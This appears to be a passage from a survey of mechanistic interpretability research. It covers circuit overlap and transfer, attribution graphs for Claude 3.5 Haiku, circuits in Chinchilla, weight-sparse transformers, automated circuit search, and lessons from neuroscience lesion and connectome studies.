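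Rai and colleagues emphasise that fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but when each direction is counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that one task. A one-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something extra.

Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all.

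Their remedy is to score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the model uses different mechanisms, which seems right, since scores could also differ between prompts for other reasons.

Differences between circuits sometimes accompany differences in performance. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and scored the importance of every edge in Gemma 2 2B for each group. The edge rankings fell into about five families. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different family from those with the longer number second, and reversing the lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. We would expect this if the model handled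 the two orders differently, but the evidence is correlational.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Rai's results suggest that some variants of a task use different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (June 2026) found that circuits can also look different even when the mechanism is the same. In their copying task, a model reads a series of unrelated words, sees the first five again, and has to produce the word that originally came next. The team varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times on each condition, with new prompts each time, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

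In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 overlap between repeated searches on the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence for separate mechanisms. Across the five models, between 87% and 93% of the edges that seemed specific to one condition appeared in only one of its three searches.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested what these edges do by adding the edges specific to one condition to a core of edges found in all five, then measuring the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio, 97%, is the *transfer efficiency*. Very little of the gain was therefore specific to the words on which ACDC had found the edges. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least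 three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. The team therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token told the model which to use. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, knocking out attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and knocking out MLP layers had the opposite effect. The same procedure then gave very different results:

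| Comparison | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency (largest Pythia model) | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Copying and memorised answers (six small models) | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

This is the best evidence so far that researchers can distinguish real differences between circuits from superficial ones. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task.

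Calling this "one mechanism" is still slightly generous. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% on common ones. The team plausibly attributes this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, but whole circuits still weren't fully interchangeable. They also swapped activations between runs on different bands, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time. But these swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer, so they reveal little about how the model computed it.

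Changing word frequency also shouldn't require a new way of copying. The results show that low overlap alone doesn't establish different mechanisms. They don't show that the failures Rai and colleagues found with larger prompt changes were harmless.

### What persists across training, scale and tasks

Bayat Makou and colleagues review two older studies that suggest algorithms can be more stable than their parts. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for IOI and other tasks in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on 300 billion tokens. Individual components changed, but the algorithms remained stable. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their attention heads, which suggests that models reuse parts for different jobs.

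Both studies compared heads rather than individual connections, which can make circuits look more alike or more complete than they are. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the components in their core, instead of only those ACDC had selected, the core's accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points.

Whether circuits persist also depends on what counts as the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond. They can have the same function, develop at the same point in training, occupy similar positions in the model, interact with its other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the space of possible weights.

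Trott compared when and where heads that attend to the previous token appeared, using nine training runs with different random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at about the same time in all the runs, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more. The consistent timing is good evidence of a regular pattern in training, although attention alone doesn't establish what a head contributes to the output.

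### When a difference matters

Two circuits describe different mechanisms if they imply different results for some input or intervention. Otherwise, they differ only in which of several interchangeable parts they list. A researcher who finds two different circuits for a task can start to investigate which is the case by repeating the search under the same conditions and measuring how much the resulting circuits overlap. If repeated searches give an overlap of 0.39, then an overlap of 0.37 between the two original circuits is about what she should expect. If repeated searches give 0.79, an overlap of 0.21 suggests a difference beyond the search's usual variation.

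Next, she can run each circuit on the other's prompts, as Rai and colleagues did. A failure wouldn't prove that the model uses two algorithms, because they compared circuits that each contained 5% of the model's edges, and a circuit that small might lack a few parts that the other prompts need. If the circuit for the first object in a list worked on the eighth after she added a few more heads of the same kind, the model would probably be using one algorithm throughout. If it needed a separate group of components with a different job, she would have better reason to think there were two.

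A circuit can work on two tasks even if the tasks don't share a mechanism. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found on a mixture of addition and entity binding worked well on both because it contained parts of both mechanisms. If knocking out one group of edges stops only addition and knocking out another stops only entity binding, the circuit contains two mechanisms, even if the circuit as a whole is faithful.

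The most decisive test requires an account of what the parts compute. Suppose one circuit for IOI identifies the repeated name by its position, while another identifies it by the name itself. Both may give the right answer on every ordinary sentence. But if a researcher patches in a signal with the wrong position and the right name, the answer should change only if the model uses the first circuit. Wang and colleagues did a version of this experiment on GPT-2 small and found that position had the larger effect. Measures of overlap and faithfulness could not have shown this, because they don't depend on what the signals mean.

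## Case studies: circuits traced in large language models

To tell whether two circuits use the same mechanism, researchers have to know what the circuits' parts compute. They first worked this out in detail for small models such as GPT-2 small. Since 2023, they have tried to do the same for much larger models, first with the same methods and later by replacing a model's neurons with parts that are easier to interpret. A team at OpenAI has instead trained new models to have small circuits.

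### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the existing methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model, once it has worked out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, gives that answer's letter. On a standard set of exam questions, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

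Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. The team found that 32 of the heads and 13 of the MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct answer letter. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into the model's run on another, it mostly gave the first question's answer.

Some of these heads, the *correct letter heads*, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The team could compress the signals that control this attention to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". With random letters in place of A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, although heads that used only list position should work with any labels. Chinchilla itself did the task badly when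 the labels were the numbers 1 to 4.

The team did not study how the model determines which answer is right, and they did not find most of the circuit before the final components. They also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They called the work labour-intensive and some of the results contradictory. They found important components despite the model's size, but still had difficulty determining what those components computed.

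### Replacing neurons with learned features

Whole attention heads and MLP layers do many unrelated jobs, and single neurons often have several meanings. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, therefore builds circuits from learned features. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

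The features of a sparse autoencoder don't show how a layer computed its activations. A *transcoder* learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can take the place of the layer's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features there and the predicted MLP output are

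$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

The JumpReLU function sets a feature to zero unless its total input passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ to bring $\hat{y}^\ell$ close to the real MLP output, while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token.

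Letting features write to many layers makes the circuits shorter. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model strengthens the signal step by step.

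Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, the two models disagree often enough that it is risky to infer how the original works from the replacement.

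To study a particular prompt, the team therefore builds a *local replacement model*. They fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. They also add an error term at each layer and token to supply whatever the features missed. The error terms guarantee that the local model matches the original's output exactly, even if the features are useless, so the important question is how much the error terms contribute to that output.

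### Computing and pruning the graph

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

The first step is to compute an *attribution graph* for the prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Fixing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the direct paths between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.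 Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the next step is to remove the unimportant ones. The pruning procedure ignores the sign of each edge and rescales the edges so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

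$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots.$$

Here is a tiny version of the Dallas graph with invented numbers:

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 70% "say Austin" features, 30% "Texas" features |
| "Say Austin" | 50% "Texas", 30% "say a capital", 20% error |
| "Say a capital" | 100% the word "capital" |
| "Texas" | 80% the word "Dallas", 20% error |

"Texas" influences the output directly and through "say Austin", so its total influence is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. The word "Dallas" has an influence of $0.65 \times 0.8 = 0.52$, the word "capital" has $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and the error nodes account for the remaining 0.27. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that traces back to the words of the prompt, here $0.52 + 0.21 = 0.73$. On one real prompt in the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer.

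By default, the procedure keeps the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then prunes the edges among them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. The procedure doesn't search for the smallest set of nodes that would give the same output, so the proofs that this search is intractable don't apply, but it also doesn't guarantee that the result is small or sufficient.

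A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers label features by reading texts that activate them, then manually group those with similar roles. In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" group feeds the "Texas" group, the "capital" group feeds "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". The published diagrams show only the groups the researchers found most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues don't test whether the selected groups are sufficient, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary features, such as ones that detect an arithmetic problem.

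### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes a replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in Haiku by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. They had chosen the labels and groups beforehand. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

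Lindsey and colleagues also swapped the intermediate step. They identified a group of "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer. They conclude that the model takes two steps on this prompt, although a shortcut also contributes.

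Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. The method holds the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to agree with the graph. If the graph predicts that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then inhibiting A will almost automatically weaken B. The effects on C and on the word are the informative ones. In this example, the drop in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may be partly a product of the method, but the switch to Sacramento isn't.

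The researchers also choose how to intervene, typically trying several ranges of layers and using the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change the output, so they use negative values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that zeroing is often not enough because their interventions capture the mechanisms only partially.

They ran a more systematic check on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in the graphs and measuring the effect on later features. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect, where 1 would mean identical order. They also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short paths through a graph are more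 trustworthy than long ones.

### How Haiku adds two numbers

Features are easiest to check in arithmetic, because researchers can run the model on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku answers 36 + 59, and recorded which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each feature.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes parallel routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One route uses the final digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other routes use the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum of around 92. Together, the routes favour 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

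The combination features are like entries in an addition table, and the team can explain why the model needs them. Suppose a feature's total input is the sum of a contribution from each number, and write $p(x, y)$ for this total on the problem $x + y$. Then

$$p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4).$$

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" adds a separate contribution from each number and fires when the total is positive. It should fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those totals must be positive. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same numbers in the same positions, so their two totals add up to the same amount. At least one of them must also be positive, and the feature would wrongly fire on that problem. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in one step, and some intermediate step has to combine the two numbers first. This argument explains part of the circuit's structure, which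 a list of important components would not do.

The interventions mostly agreed with this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the final-digit route but left the estimate of the sum's size largely intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such numbers.

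Labelling features was difficult even for addition. From text examples alone, the team had thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could correct this by checking every two-digit addition problem. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so similar mistakes about the features behind a refusal would be much harder to notice.

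### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Fixed attention patterns cause many of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Older work on induction heads explains that these heads attend to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt".

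The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens after that letter, but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Lieberum and colleagues had earlier examined attention directly in Chinchilla and could describe part of this missing step, so combining the two approaches could be useful.

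In other cases, error nodes hide the computation. When the team gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious gap for safety, because unusual inputs are the ones people most want to understand, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on them.

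The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which other features suppress when the prompt contains a familiar name. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive, and there are millions of inactive features to consider.

Each graph covers one prompt, and its features may not recur in the graph for another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They can group different features under one label, such as "say 'during'", but the grouping is laborious and probably loses information. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. They also found that human labels for features were generally more reliable than automatic ones.

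Computing time is less of an obstacle than the time needed to read and label each graph, which is harder to reduce. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Researchers can then reuse the transcoder for every prompt. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of openly available models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report, on the website Neuronpedia, replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

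### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) try to avoid much of this labour by training a transformer with most of its weights forced to zero. In an ordinary network, two layers of 1,000 neurons can have a million non-zero weights between them. If only 5,000 may be non-zero, each neuron in the second layer has on average five inputs, and a person can follow them individually. The restriction also makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

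To test the approach, the team pruned sparse and ordinary ("dense") models to find small circuits for a set of simple tasks. On average, the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely impaired performance on the task, which showed that the rest of the model couldn't compensate.

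In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a member of the team compares the new circuits with Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification, which contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. According to the post, the new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one fully in a day. The tests are also stricter in one respect, because they replace the values of ablated parts with averages over the whole training text instead of over similar prompts.

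The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, as the post partly acknowledges, because it is between a circuit in an existing model and circuits in models built to be readable. The readable models keep only some of their ability to model language, and the post says the approach can't itself scale to the most advanced models. The near-term hope is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018. The factor of 16 doesn't reflect this loss of capability, because it comes from models that predict text about equally well. A dense model can presumably reach that level with far less computation.

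The factor of 16 is evidence both for and against the circuit hypothesis. A network can perform simple tasks with very small circuits, but ordinary training seems to spread the same tasks over many more parts. That makes it harder to argue that the models people use must have small circuits.

Gao and colleagues connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. Training also rewards mixtures of sparse and dense layers for predicting text well. If the mixtures do predict well, the two models' activations are compatible, but the models could still compute them in different ways. A circuit found in the sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about the dense one, just as an attribution graph is a hypothesis about Haiku. Gao and colleagues leave explaining even a small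 slice of an existing model to future work.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether sparse models are readable outside the circuits researchers choose to study. It examines single weights in a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and a dense model of 70 million parameters used as a control. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense ones. This evidence is less selective than a few chosen circuits, but it comes from small models. A weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining weights one at a time doesn't automatically explain a behaviour.

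One reader of the OpenAI post doubted that complete understanding is possible at any scale. The reader argued that a person can't keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that even answering a narrow question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The reader had once hoped for good approximate arguments, but thought that backup behaviour and negative heads made these hard in practice too.

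### Automating the analysis

If people can't read enough circuits, perhaps AI systems could do it for them. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability as one of six research directions and propose guardrails for using it alongside human analysis.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, automates part of the work with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The system is a small network that removes edges from GPT-2 small until it decides to stop. EAP-IG first selects the 3,000 most promising of about 32,000 edges. The network can then cut up to 30 edges at a time or all the remaining edges from one component. If $K$ is the number of edges at the start, $k$ the number still present and $f$ the circuit's faithfulness, the reward is the change in

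$$w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0, \tau - f).$$

The first term rewards smaller circuits, and the second imposes a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target $\tau$.

Khadka trained one network to find circuits for twelve behaviours, four variants of each of three tasks, and then applied it to seven new behaviours without further training. On a simple syllogism, it found a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83, where the full model scores 1. A short period of extra training reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.92. For six of the behaviours, earlier work had identified important components, and the circuits included nearly all of them. However, a circuit with hundreds of edges could include many heads without singling out the important ones.

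This makes the search reusable, but Khadka acknowledges that searching separately for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation. The system also doesn't interpret what it finds. In the Dallas example, it would roughly replace the pruning step, and a person would still have to recognise the Texas features and think of swapping in California features. An AI system that took over those steps would relieve the main bottleneck, but someone would need to check its explanations, preferably with interventions it hadn't used to produce them.

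The largest of these models with a published size is still Chinchilla, which Lieberum and colleagues studied in 2023. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now two years old. Much of the work from 2026 uses far smaller models. GPT-2 small has about 120 million parameters, and the largest models in recent comparisons of circuits across prompts have 8 or 9 billion.

### What selected cases can establish

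A successful case study can refute a general claim about what models do. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features at the line break altered the probability of the final word, while changing them at other positions had no effect. This case is enough to show that the model sometimes plans ahead, rather than always improvising one word at a time and finding a rhyme at the end of the line.

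The case study doesn't show how often the model plans words in advance. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words it planned. A failed case study usually can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The same problem affects the estimate that a quarter of prompts gave insight. If researchers try 100 prompts and understand something about 25 of them, the other 75 might have no small circuit, or they might have circuits that the tools can't detect. Assuming the 25 explanations are right, anywhere from 25% to 100% of these prompts could have a findable circuit, depending on how good the tools become.

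The prompts were also not a random sample of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools. Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on cases where attention wasn't the crucial part of the computation. Simple facts, short sums and rhymes have obvious intermediate steps researchers can look for, but what to look for is much less clear when a model judges whether an argument is convincing. Studying more hand-picked examples wouldn't remove this bias.

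To estimate how many behaviours have findable circuits, researchers would need to choose prompts at random, decide in advance what counts as an explanation, and report every failure. Ameisen and colleagues took a step towards this by scoring their graphs on 260 randomly chosen pieces of text, limited to tokens that the model predicted correctly but without very high confidence. However, the scores measure how much influence passes through features instead of error nodes, so a graph could score well without helping a reader understand how the model arrived at its answer.

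## Comparison with neuroscience: whether a located circuit is an explanation

An attribution graph can trace most of a model's answer to labelled features and still leave a reader unsure how the model reached it. Neuroscientists, who also look for circuits by switching parts off and watching how behaviour changes, have had this problem for decades and have had time to find out what goes wrong. Not every difficulty carries over, because artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. But some of the mistakes come from how researchers draw conclusions from experiments, and making the experiments easier doesn't prevent them.

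### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a brain works, so it is hard to check whether the methods of neuroscience find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried these methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in the Atari game console. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending two numbers to a unit that adds them. This adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

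An earlier team had photographed the chip's silicon, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording could record or disable any transistor in this simulation. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. In the lesion experiment, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

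| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

None of the 186 transistors in the second row specialises in a single game, though the row could be read that way. Each is part of a simple operation, such as adding two bits, and a game fails if it needs that operation before the first frame. Suppose only Donkey Kong, while starting up, adds two numbers whose sum carries into the highest bit. Disabling the transistor that handles the carry would then stop only Donkey Kong, although many other programs would need it too. The experiment would correctly show that the transistor is necessary for the game, but calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would misdescribe what it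 does.

The other methods gave results that looked a lot like findings about brains. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct connection with brightness. The average activity in each area of the chip had its own rhythms, as it does in brain regions, but these were a by-product of the computation. An algorithm that sorted the transistors by their wiring found several types, though the chip has only one physical type. A statistical test for influence between areas found some real connections and missed others. Another technique summarised all the activity with six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These matches are correct, but they explain very little about how the chip processes information.

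This is a warning about lists of important components, including the circuits that ACDC returns, but it is less damaging to the best work on circuits. Jonas and Kording suggest that experimenters would learn much more from lesions if they could control exactly what the chip was computing at the time. Circuit researchers can get closer to this, as Wang and colleagues did when they changed the position of a repeated name separately from its identity. Jonas and Kording also think a better theory would have helped. Someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one, but nobody has a comparable list of parts to look for in a language model.

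"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges that brains are very different from processors. Language models are very different from processors too. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 44% of cases, while GPT-2 small could still identify indirect objects almost as well after losing all its name mover heads. Removing one part at a time will therefore tend to make too many parts of the chip seem essential and too few parts of the model.

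### Complete wiring diagrams

Some neuroscientists hope to map every connection first and work out the functions afterwards. *Mapping mammalian synaptic connectivity* dates the word "connectome", meaning a complete map of the connections in a brain or brain area, to 2005. In 2009 the US National Institutes of Health launched the Human Connectome Project to chart large-scale connections in healthy people. *Meeting the brain on its own terms* quotes one group's hypothesis that the brain's wiring "shapes the operations and processes of human cognition".

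"The Mind of a Mouse", a 2020 commentary, discusses mapping a mouse's connectome, which is all the connections in its brain. In *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, Gomez-Marin (2021) objects largely to the commentary's title. He calls a map of connections "horizontal" because it stays at one level of description. A claim about what the mouse perceives or decides is "vertical" because it connects that level to others, and the map doesn't supply that connection. The commentary says that if a worm's connectome were as long as an airline seat is wide, the mouse's would reach from Boston to Lisbon. Gomez-Marin replies that someone could photograph every inch of that journey without learning whether the traveller was going to a wedding or a funeral.

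His main evidence is the worm, whose complete connectome scientists have had for many years. He accepts that it has helped them design and interpret experiments, but he thinks it has taught them virtually nothing about the worm's behaviour. The map leaves out the types of cell, the nature of the connections, the chemicals that change how easily neurons fire, and the worm's body and surroundings. He adds that the same circuit can serve different functions and that different circuits can serve the same function.

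"Virtually nothing" is polemical, and he gives no way of measuring it. He also says that connectomes can be very useful for understanding how animals produce simple movements. Jonas and Kording needed their chip's wiring diagram to simulate it.

Most of the gaps Gomez-Marin lists don't exist in an artificial network. The weights are a complete wiring diagram, including the exact strength of every connection, and researchers know the formula for each unit's response. If a complete map were enough, they would understand a language model as soon as its training ended. They don't, and this is better evidence for his central point than the worm is, because missing biology could explain why they don't understand the worm.

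### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

Neuroscientists also try to learn what a region does by switching it off. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found that the result can depend on how long the region has been off.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after permanent damage to the motor cortex. But when the team used a drug to temporarily silence part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, they became much worse at the task. The team later destroyed that area in one of these rats and found no effect on the skill ten days afterwards. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team discovered the discrepancy after accidentally damaging one animal's motor cortex during an injection.

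To find out why this happened, they turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits scientists understand better. A region called HVC is essential for the song and controls its timing, and a region called Nif sends signals to HVC. When the team silenced Nif with the drug, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as a young bird's first attempts. The same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not explain the change. In five other birds, the team destroyed Nif. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were close to normal.

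The two silent days could have hidden an early effect, so the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain in other birds while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's activity fell sharply and some of the songs were badly degraded. Both recovered over the next few days. Relearning can't easily explain the recovery, because the birds that lost Nif on both sides had recovered before they sang again.

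Otchy and colleagues think that HVC can produce the song by itself but is adjusted to a certain amount of input. They simulated HVC as a chain of groups of neurons, each triggering the next. Without Nif, many neurons no longer received enough input to fire, so the activity slowed and often stopped early. The chain worked again when the neurons gradually became easier to excite. The real songs also slowed and broke off early before they recovered, though the team can't rule out other explanations.

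They distinguish between *permissive* and *instructive* circuits. An instructive circuit contributes information or computation that the behaviour needs and can't get elsewhere. A permissive one has to be active for the behaviour to occur, but contributes no essential information. For example, a computer needs its power supply to do arithmetic, but the power supply doesn't do the arithmetic. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, but it is instructive when a young bird learns to imitate one.

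In a later songbird study, *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used 200-millisecond flashes of light to disturb Nif's connections to HVC in four singing birds, and detected no change in the song. So a sudden disturbance isn't always disruptive, and its size and duration probably matter. In another later study, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, but some HVC activity remained abnormal, so normal behaviour after damage doesn't prove that the original mechanism is working again.

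### Self-repair in language models

Language models also compensate for damage, and they do it within a single run. Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over from the name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether it also happens outside one narrow task. They ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, on the full range of text used in training, and found self-repair throughout. Later components restored part of the ablated head's direct effect on the output, though the amount varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and they sometimes overcorrected.

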